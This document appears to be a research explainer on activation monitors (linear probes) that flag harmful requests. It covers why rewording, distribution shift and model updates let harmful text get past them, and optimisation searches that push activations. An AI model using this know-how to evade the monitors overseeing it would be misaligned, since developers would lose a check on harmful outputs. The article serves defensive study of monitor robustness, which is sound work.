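# Natural-language inputs that evade activation-based safety monitors

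## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean for text to evade one?

An activation monitor is a detector for harmful or deceptive behaviour in a language model. Its input is the numbers that the model computes between receiving text and producing it, rather than the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and other researchers have built monitors meant to detect when a model is lying. All of these monitors make mistakes, and some texts can get past them.

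### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It holds a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and it replaces each token of the input with the matching row, the token's embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector (the list of numbers) at each position. Part of the addition comes from attention, which gathers information from the tokens up to that point, and part from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. For a single token at layer $\ell$:

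$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Each layer only adds to what it receives, so we can picture a running sum, called the residual stream, that passes through the model. Later papers usually credit this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the sum after the last layer.

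An activation is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces 1,600 activations, each a vector of several thousand numbers. Attention works only backwards, so a word's activations depend on the text before it but not on the text after it. Activations are informative because the same word has different ones in different sentences. Changing the wording early in a text can therefore alter the activations of every later token.

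### How a linear probe works

The simplest activation monitor, and a very common one, is the linear probe. To build one, a developer gathers texts with labels (harmful or benign, for instance), runs them through the model and saves the activations from a chosen layer. A few hundred examples are enough, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes. The developer then fits one weight for each component of the activation, plus a constant. The score of a token with activation $h$ is

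$$s = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit $w$ and $b$. It uses the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ to turn the score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring those numbers as close as possible to the labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The language model itself does not change.

A probe with weights $w = (2,\ -1,\ 0)$ and bias $b = -1$ gives the toy activation $h = (1.5,\ 0.5,\ 4)$ a score of 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, which $\sigma$ converts to 0.82. Changing the third component of $h$ from 4 to 400 would leave the score at 1.5, because its weight is zero. Real probes spread their weight over thousands of components, but their weights also pick out one direction in activation space, and changes at right angles to that direction do not affect the score.

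A text of 100 tokens gives 100 scores, which the developer combines into one using a pooling rule. Suppose five tokens score +4 and the other 95 score −1. The mean is −0.75 and the maximum is 4, so with a threshold of zero, a monitor that pools by the mean doesn't flag the text, but one that pools by the maximum does. Pooling by the maximum has the opposite weakness, since a single odd token can trigger a false alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules for detecting conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. The rules included the mean, the maximum, the last token's score alone, and averages that give extra weight to some tokens. The averages over all tokens did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation seldom depend on one word, and the last token alone consistently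 did badly.

The monitor then compares the pooled score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the monitor raises a flag, and the developer can block the request or pass the case to a slower but better detector. Some monitors use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum, or combine several layers, but they also compare a final score with a threshold.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a probe has scored ten texts, five harmful and five benign, on the scale from 0 to 1:

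| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 |
| Benign | 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags three of the five harmful texts and one of the five benign ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful inputs it fails to flag, is 40%, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags, is 20%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or 60% here. Raising the threshold to 0.8 eliminates the false positive but increases the miss rate to 60%. Lowering it to 0.35 reduces the miss rate to 20% but increases the false-positive rate to 40%.

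AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one. The ten texts make 25 such pairs, and the harmful text scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. One of the probes that McKenzie and colleagues built had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model they tried as a detector. A 1% rate is not especially strict, since it means 10,000 false alarms per million benign requests. Comparisons between monitors can also mislead, because any monitor catches more if it flags more. In *Faithful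 Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore set the thresholds so that every detector flags the same number of benign prompts before they count what each one catches.

### Why developers want such monitors

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. Developers can also screen traffic with a text classifier, a separate language model that judges the text of each exchange, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost if the classifier is as capable as the model it guards. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds only a weighted sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token.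 Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion per token, or some 20,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues compared single-layer probes with language models of several sizes and found computational savings of up to six orders of magnitude.

The other attraction, which is more of a hope, is that activations might reveal an intention that the words conceal. *GAVEL* (2026), which proposes activation monitoring based on explicit rules, gives the possibility of such concealment as the reason for not relying on the text alone. For example, a model might write a polite and plausible answer while its activations carry some trace that the answer is false.

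Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, with mixed results. Their monitors were small trainable add-ons that were more flexible than a linear probe and had access to the whole model's internal states. In a preliminary check, they randomly either added a fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracted it, and the monitors could tell which they had done. Activations can therefore hold information that isn't in any text, and a monitor can detect it.

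The researchers then tested whether monitors could predict behaviour, specifically whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or because of an instruction that someone had planted in material the model retrieved. Some monitors used the internal states from the original run, while others used states from a rerun in which the researchers had paraphrased the input, packed the whole conversation into one message, or added a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation). Monitors using the original states did best in every setting, but never beat the strongest alternative by more than 0.014 AUROC. Evidently, most of the information the monitors needed could be recovered from the text if the same model processed it again.

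The advantage was larger for inputs where a paraphrase changed the model's behavior, which are the inputs that matter most when someone varies the wording to evade a monitor. Still, on this evidence, the fact that an activation monitor needs little compute is a stronger reason to use one than any special ability to detect hidden intentions.

### Prompt monitors and answer monitors

A prompt monitor scores the activations that the model computes while it processes the user's request. It can produce this score before the model starts to reply, so the developer can stop the exchange before anything harmful appears. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe are prompt monitors. The drawback is that the score is based only on the request, before it is known whether the model will comply or how useful its reply will be.

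An answer monitor, such as the probe of Cunningham and colleagues, scores each token as the model writes it and can stop a reply partway through. Deception probes also need an answer to work on, because they distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. An answer monitor is closer to the behaviour developers care about, but it has to judge unfinished text. Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges that open with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. Because the labels cover whole exchanges, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The researchers changed the training procedure to avoid this.

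### What counts as evasion

A text evades a monitor when two conditions hold together: the harmful or deceptive behaviour is present, and the score stays below the threshold. If $B(x)$ is 1 when text $x$ comes with the behaviour and 0 otherwise, $s(x)$ is the pooled score and $\tau$ is the threshold, then evasion means

$$B(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) < \tau$$

Text evades a monitor only if it gets a low score and the model still gives a harmful answer. If someone rewrites a request for malware until its score drops, but the model answers the new version with a harmless essay on computer security, the monitor has correctly given a low score to a harmless exchange. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack prompts, and used an automatic rater to check that the answers to the new versions were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the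 answer is harmful and the monitor raised no flag at any point while the model was writing it. They concede that this may understate the number of successes, presumably because a flag near the end of a reply comes after the user has seen most of it.

A prompt monitor may give a harmful request a low score, and the model may still refuse it. This is a miss because the prompt is labelled harmful, but it is not an evasion because no harmful behaviour followed. Counts of missed prompts can therefore be higher than counts of evasions.

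If someone rewords the harmful text above that scored 0.70, and the new version scores 0.35 but the model gives the same harmful answer as before, that is a real evasion. Across the ten texts, it raises the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 40% to 60%, but lowers the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.76.

The input also has to be something that a user could send. Hard text is input made of real tokens. Each token selects one row of the model's embedding table, so a user can't produce a vector that lies between rows. A researcher with access to the model's internals can make an embedding perturbation, which alters the input vectors directly, to values that need not match any token. This makes a monitor easier to fool, because the researcher can adjust a vector in tiny steps in whatever direction lowers the monitor's score, whereas text can change only by whole tokens. A successful embedding perturbation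 exposes a weakness in the monitor but doesn't establish whether any text has the same effect. Oldfield and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream two-thirds of the way up the model, which is even further from anything a user could do. By contrast, the ready-made jailbreaks in the tests of Kramár and colleagues (prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse) produce hard text, because they are rules for turning one string of text into another.

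### Three routes to a miss

Hard text can score below the threshold without anyone intending it. For example, a monitor trained on short English questions might later receive a long conversation in Portuguese. A difference between a monitor's training data and the data it later receives is called a distribution shift, and the shift is unoptimized if nobody designed it to fool the monitor. Some shifts involving hostile text are unoptimized too. Mishra and colleagues tested monitors on reworded requests, some with persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers, but the rewording was not designed to fool the monitors, so any failure was a side effect of the rewording.

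Text can also evade a monitor because someone wrote it to do so. Researchers simulate this with adaptive tests, in which people or programs write inputs to get past a specific defence and often try again after a failure. Even if a monitor misses only 2% of harmful requests that weren't written to evade it, a person who can retry can search for the requests it misses.

Finally, even ordinary text can evade a monitor if the model's activations change. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ fit the activations of one version of a model, so the same words get a different score when those activations change. Further training can change the activations. An instruction in the prompt might too, if models have some control over their own activations, a question that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) examines. Yet developers and researchers mostly test a monitor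 on the model they built it for, according to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026).

Activations can change without causing a monitor to miss unsafe text. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them, unchanged, to eight models that developers had made by training those four further. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On test prompts from the same dataset as the probes' training data, AUROC nevertheless changed by no more than 0.027 in either direction, so unsafe prompts still mostly ranked above safe ones. But AUROC measures only ranking. If every score dropped by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, and a developer who kept the old threshold would miss more unsafe prompts than before.

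## Why can rewording move a monitor's score without changing what the model does?

Rewording a request changes its activations in many directions at once. A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, while the model's answer depends on many. If the new wording moves an activation from $h$ to $h'$, the score changes by

$$s(h') - s(h) = w \cdot (h' - h)$$

so all that counts is how far the activation has moved along $w$. If the probe puts some of its weight on a direction that the answer doesn't depend on, two activations can lead to the same answer and still get different scores.

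### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only a harm component, which grows as the request becomes more harmful, and a style component, which grows as the wording becomes more curt. Suppose also that the model's answer depends only on the harm component, so curt and chatty requests for the same malware get the same answer. In the training data, harmful requests also happen to be curt and lie near (2, 2), while benign requests lie near (0, 0). Both components predict the label equally well, so logistic regression spreads the weight over both. Say the resulting probe has weights (1, 1), a constant of −3 and a threshold of 0. The table compares this probe with one that gives style no weight.

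| Request | Activation (harm, style) | Weights (1, 1), constant −3 | Weights (2, 0), constant −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and curt | (2, 2) | +1, flagged | +2, flagged |
| The same request in another style | (2, 0) | −1, missed | +2, flagged |
| Benign and very curt | (0, 4) | +1, false alarm | −2, passed |

The rewording lowers the style part by 2. Since the style part has a weight of 1, the score also drops by 2. The request passes, and the model still writes the malware. The weight on style also causes the false alarm on the benign request. The second probe gets all three requests right, but a developer has no reason to prefer it based on the training data, because both probes classify every training request correctly.

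Real activations have thousands of components, so there are more ways for this kind of accident to happen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes on such large vectors are at considerable risk of learning spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

Feature directions can also overlap inside the model, whatever the training data. Suppose a unit of harm moves the activation by (1, 0) and a unit of curtness moves it by (1, 1). A probe that scores only the first component then responds to both. To cancel the curtness, it needs weights (1, −1), which give a score of 1 for harm and 0 for curtness. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates the general case, in which the second feature shears the cloud of activations, so the probe's weights no longer point along the feature it is meant to detect.

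*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, because the paper aims to find the direction that represents truth inside the model. It proposes using the vector from the average false statement to the average true one instead. The tilt is useful for a monitor because it cancels the unwanted feature. However, training can correct only for features that vary in the training data, so it can't correct for a style that never appeared there. The difference of averages wouldn't help with the curt requests in the table either. The average harmful request is at (2, 2) and the average benign one is at (0, 0), so the difference points along the same diagonal as the faulty probe.

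### What a probe weighs and what a model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They prompted the model to judge factual statements deceptively and applied a truthfulness probe to its activations. They then split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a fixed list, here of 16,384.

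The researchers ranked these features by how closely each one lines up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in it would push the model between answering "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the probe did rely on some features the model uses, but most of the features it weighted heavily were not among those that most affected the answer.

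The researchers then deleted features from the activations and let the model continue. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. On statements the researchers had held back from the ranking, the gap in flipped answers was narrower, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

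The geometry is the same as in the toy example, but the numbers are less tidy. Some changes to the activations move the score a lot and the answer only a little. The evidence comes from one probe on one model, and the researchers edited the activations directly, so it doesn't show that any wording would make the same changes.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch in probes that predict a number rather than a class. Probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tended to point in directions along which activations hardly vary. They predicted their targets well, but moving activations along those directions had no effect on the output in either a small test model or Llama-2-7B. Probes fitted with a suitable penalty did find directions that affected the output. A developer who fits a probe without such a penalty may therefore get good test results from a direction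 that has little to do with the model's behaviour.

### Three kinds of failure

A monitor that makes errors on new text may need a new threshold, a new probe or a different source of information. Refitting the threshold, and then the whole probe, on labelled examples of the new text helps show which of these it needs.

**Rewording can shift all the scores by the same amount.** If every user became less curt, the style part of the score might fall by 2 for harmful and benign requests alike. Typical harmful requests would then score −1 instead of +1, and typical benign ones −5 instead of −3. The old threshold of 0 would miss all the harmful requests, but they would still rank above the benign ones, so a threshold of −2 would catch them.

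Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found score shifts of this kind when the model changed rather than the text. They set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze it together with the probe, and replaced the model with another released version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause that rise. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one, where the monitor had become too permissive. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

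*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a shift in scores caused by new inputs. Its probe predicts whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, 3,093 of 3,913 scores were above 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 the probe called almost every case "ready". On the seven test sets where "ready" cases were rarest, refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap to the best possible threshold. However, even the best threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than answering "not ready" every time. Moving the threshold also can't improve the probe's ranking of cases, which was mediocre, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.76.

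Scores can also bunch together, making harmful and benign texts harder to separate. Shire and Kim summarise an experiment in which Varshney used constructed scores to simulate both a shift in scores and this bunching. A new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost to the bunching.

**The useful direction changes.** In the table, the reworded harmful request scores −1 and the curt benign one scores +1, so any threshold low enough to catch the first also flags the second. The developer needs new weights, such as (2, 0) with a constant of −2.

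Tsatsos derives how much less a probe separates harmful from benign activations when its direction is wrong. Separation is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If both groups have the same spread in every direction, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the best probe's separation. The faulty probe's weights (1, 1) lie at 45 degrees to (2, 0), so it keeps 71%. If the best probe has a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, the faulty one has a separation of 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84.

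The loss is larger when styles vary widely. If the style part varies three times as much as the harm part, the faulty probe's AUROC falls to 0.67, while the probe that ignores style stays at 0.92. The loss can also be smaller for real activations than for a round cloud. In the models Tsatsos tested, the old probes kept more separation than the cosine rule predicts. The angle alone therefore doesn't predict the loss well.

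*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and found that the directions they rely on change between tasks. A two-dimensional projection partly separated correct from incorrect answers when it was fitted on the same kind of data, but the separation largely collapsed when it was fitted on different tasks. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still did well, so the activations still contained the information, but encoded it differently. This change was greatest in datasets with long answers.

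**The information is absent.** If harmful and benign requests have the same distribution of activations after rewording, no probe on those activations can beat guessing, however flexible it is. Activations at other tokens or layers may still differ, so a developer could try a probe elsewhere in the model. But if two requests have identical wording and differ only in what the users intend to do with the answer, neither the text nor the activations can reveal the difference.

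For linear probes, the information can be useless without being absent. Suppose harmful requests lie at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and benign ones at (2, 0) and (0, 2), all equally common. A small neural network could learn to separate them. But both groups have the same average, (1, 1), and *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant. The proof applies to any convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards), including the one that logistic regression minimises. For such a loss $L$, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average activation. With label $y$ and a shared average $\mu$, this gives

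$$\mathbb{E}[L(w \cdot h + b,\ y)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[L(w \cdot \mu + b,\ y)]$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every request the same score, $w \cdot \mu + b$. Logistic regression therefore could not do better than setting all its weights to zero. A hand-drawn line could still put three of the four points on the correct side, because the theorem is about the loss rather than the number of errors.

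### Which activations can text reach?

The toy example has so far let an activation move freely, but text can only move it to certain points. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token prompts. Because that number is finite, the activations these prompts produce are isolated points. Embedding perturbations can also reach the gaps between them.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied whether text can match the results of activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. ("Almost surely" means with probability one, when chance sets the model's parameters before training.)

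The proof considers the distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. This distance varies so smoothly with the model's parameters that it is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set with no volume. One set of parameters with a non-zero distance rules out the first possibility. Someone could choose a steering vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

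The researchers also tested three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. A search algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers forced it to choose the nearest tokens, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the ordinary answer. In another test, some prompts stopped one of the models from refusing, as steering does, but their activations were further from the steered ones than the plain request's were. The same behaviour can evidently come from quite different internal states, which is a problem for any monitor that has learned to recognise only one of them.

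But the theorem offers little protection to a monitor, because it concerns only exact matches. No number with two decimals equals π, but 3.14 is within 0.002 of it. An activation passes a linear probe if it is anywhere on the low side of the threshold, which is half of the space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation, so the theorem doesn't rule out text that fools the monitor.

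A bound on distance would be more useful. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) derives one for a single attention block. It limits the outputs that a prompt can produce, using the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how far each matrix can stretch a vector. But a model alternates many attention and feed-forward blocks, so this bound doesn't determine how far text can move the score of a probe in a middle layer.

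### Text written to raise a chosen feature

Without such a theory, the best evidence comes from attempts to write text that strongly activates a chosen direction or feature. Researchers do this mainly to find out what a feature responds to. The results are relevant to monitors because lowering a linear probe's score is the same task as raising the activation along the opposite direction.

In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for twelve-token prompts that strongly activated random directions in Pythia-12B, an open model. They tested 50 directions at each of seven layers, using a program that repeatedly substituted tokens to raise the activation. When the text could be as odd as necessary, the program reached higher activations than 1,024 random prompts or the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. It could shift the residual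 stream at all seven layers, though least in the middle ones.

The search made these gains by producing less fluent prompts. The researchers measured fluency by cross-entropy, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the tokens on average. It is about 3.7 for natural passages of that length. When they kept only prompts below 6, roughly the upper end of the natural range, the best ones reached only about as far along a random direction as passages from the corpus.

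Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, had more success with 205 features picked from sparse autoencoders. They allowed text with a cross-entropy of 3 to 9, which they consider the range of human text, although the upper part is unusual for short passages by Thompson and colleagues' standard. For 96.9% of the features, their best search program found text in this range that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest known example from a text corpus. GPT-4o, which had descriptions and examples of each feature but no access to the model's internals, wrote fluent text but beat the corpus example on only 17.3% of the features. Graham and colleagues still conclude that existing methods lack the fluency and control that practical safety work requires.

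The program can also raise a number more easily than it can preserve the text's meaning. In one test, it had to edit a story about a politician's healthcare plan to make the model more likely to predict the word "rash" than "sound". It produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition.

The success of a search depends heavily on its target. Graham and colleagues also tried to recover secret triggers from models that they or others had trained to misbehave when the trigger appeared. Searching for the misbehaviour itself recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens, probably because a partly correct password earns no reward. The same approach recovered nothing from a model whose trigger was any sign of an audit. But when the researchers trained a linear probe on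 examples of that trigger and used the probe's direction as the target, the resulting text set off the misbehaviour in nearly 100% of cases. A linear score changes with every token, so it shows whether a search is getting closer. This feedback helps researchers, and it would also help an attacker who could see a monitor's scores.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a newer search method that reached a higher activation than a standard earlier one on 70.4% of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Adding stronger fluency penalties to the earlier method led to lower activations. Results also varied between runs from the same starting prompt, typically by a fifth of the feature's highest known activation. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable text exists.

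A text that evades a monitor must preserve the request and the model's answer to it, which none of these programs had to do. An experiment by Cardoso and colleagues on raising two features at once comes closer, because one text had to meet two conditions. It worked for some pairs, usually a feature that responds to a particular word and one that responds to a broad topic. Other pairs failed because their patterns excluded each other. For an evasive text, how much lowering the score conflicts with preserving the request and answer depends on the probe. With weights (2, 0), the score falls only if the harm part is reduced, which changes the answer. With weights (1, 1), a change of style is enough to lower the score.

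## What do harmfulness probes learn from their training data?

A harmfulness probe puts weight on whatever separates the harmful requests in its training data from the benign ones, and harm is seldom the only difference. Researchers usually take the two groups from different public datasets, which different people compiled for different purposes, so the groups can also differ in topic, grammar and punctuation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every prompt from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of those from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, had any final punctuation. That feature alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe on the last token could easily learn it, because the last token of each AdvBench prompt would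 be the full stop.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful requests mostly learn superficial patterns rather than harm. In their experiments, probes missed some harmful requests and flagged some harmless ones. Only the misses can be part of an evasion, but the false alarms help identify which features of a text a probe responds to.

### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

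The probes in these experiments were support vector machines, another standard way of drawing a boundary between two groups, and they used the last layer's activation at the last token. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% for every model and every combination of datasets.

For a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains only benign ones. The table gives the results for the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

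| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Dolly requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |
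| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.4% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The probe on Llama-3.1-70B missed 99.5% of the HarmBench requests, although nobody had written them to get past it. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval did better, but still caught only 10.5% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 12.1% to 43.4% of AdvBench. The researchers didn't check whether the models would have complied with the prompts, so these are misses rather than evasions.

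Grammar is a plausible cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca of instructions, so a probe could get nearly perfect results on familiar data by flagging questions. It would classify most of AdvBench as harmless, because AdvBench consists of direct instructions. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately, but the researchers' other tests suggest that probes respond to phrasing.

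### Harmless requests that set off the probe

Wang and colleagues first tested how well a classifier could do from word counts alone. They used naive Bayes, which learns how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in harmful and in benign texts, and adds up the evidence for each class. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Because vocabulary is nearly enough to classify these texts, a probe's high accuracy on the same data is no evidence that the probe detects anything deeper. Nor is it evidence that the probe uses the same words, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

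In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in the requests with harmless ones while preserving the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests were then tested on these "cleaned" versions, and their accuracy fell from about 99% or more to between 8% and 37%. Because the cleaned requests were harmless, this means the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful.

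GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests, keeping their harmless content but changing the sentence structure. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Any harm left in the cleaned requests would presumably have survived the paraphrasing, so phrasing better explains most of the false alarms. The training data contained few benign requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training rarely penalized the probes for relying on phrasing.

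Paraphrasing requests that are still harmful would be the more important experiment for evasion. If a probe responds to phrasing, rewording harmful requests should lower their scores too. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the cleaned requests, but later work, described below, tested harmful ones.

The last test examined the effect of individual words. It used XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too much. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts, most of which sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the 250 prompts.

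A monitor can make fewer of these errors. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a text classifier that wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, although it was trained on other data. But defenses other than activation monitors can also rely on trigger words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found this reliance in models fine-tuned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in their input. Adding a single word or symbol typical of attacks to a harmless prompt increased false refusals by up to 50%.

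### Is the ranking lost as well?

Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, based on experiments that varied the layer, the classifier and the model. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did poorly, catching between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. A small neural network wrongly flagged most of the cleaned requests, as the support vector machine had. Results were similar for models with and without instruction tuning.

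The researchers also asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the benign ones. The models can evidently identify harmful requests, although this doesn't establish that the last token's activation contains the answer when they haven't been asked.

All these checks used narrow training data, usually one harmful dataset and one benign one, and judged each probe at a single threshold. As the previous section explained, a shift in all the scores can cause many misses without changing their ranking. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are consistent with almost any ranking. Its probe flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. The AUROC would be 0.946 if the remaining HarmBench requests all scored above the remaining Dolly requests, but 0.005 if they all scored below every Dolly request.

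A developer who wanted to flag no more than 5.4% of requests like those in Dolly could not lower the threshold, and so would catch no more than 0.5% of HarmBench. Across the two training sets and seven models, nine of the fourteen probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. For those nine, no threshold would give useful results at a low false-positive rate on this mixture of requests. A poor threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the near-zero accuracy, although that accuracy doesn't prove that the probes had entirely lost the ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

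Tsatsos reports a case in which the threshold does explain much of the failure. The probes were trained on XSTest, including its harmful prompts, and tested on another dataset, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Yet the same probes separated those OR-Bench prompts from Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. Most of the harmful OR-Bench prompts still scored above ordinary requests, but they scored lower than the harmful XSTest prompts.

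The choice of training data makes a large difference too. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and fitted a direction to 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. This direction separated HarmBench from unused Alpaca prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.961 across 12 small models. Neither these probes nor those of Wang and colleagues were trained on HarmBench. A likely reason for the better result is that AdvBench resembles HarmBench more closely than a list of questions does, although the two studies also used different models, layers and pooling rules.

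Training on a wider mixture helps even when the test data is unfamiliar. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected 18 datasets, repeatedly trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. On direct harmful requests it caught 64.7% with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, or 69.7% with a rate of 6.8%. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught between 7.5% and 41.7%. The wider mixture prevented the collapse, but the probe still caught far fewer requests than Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, which caught 97.4% with a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

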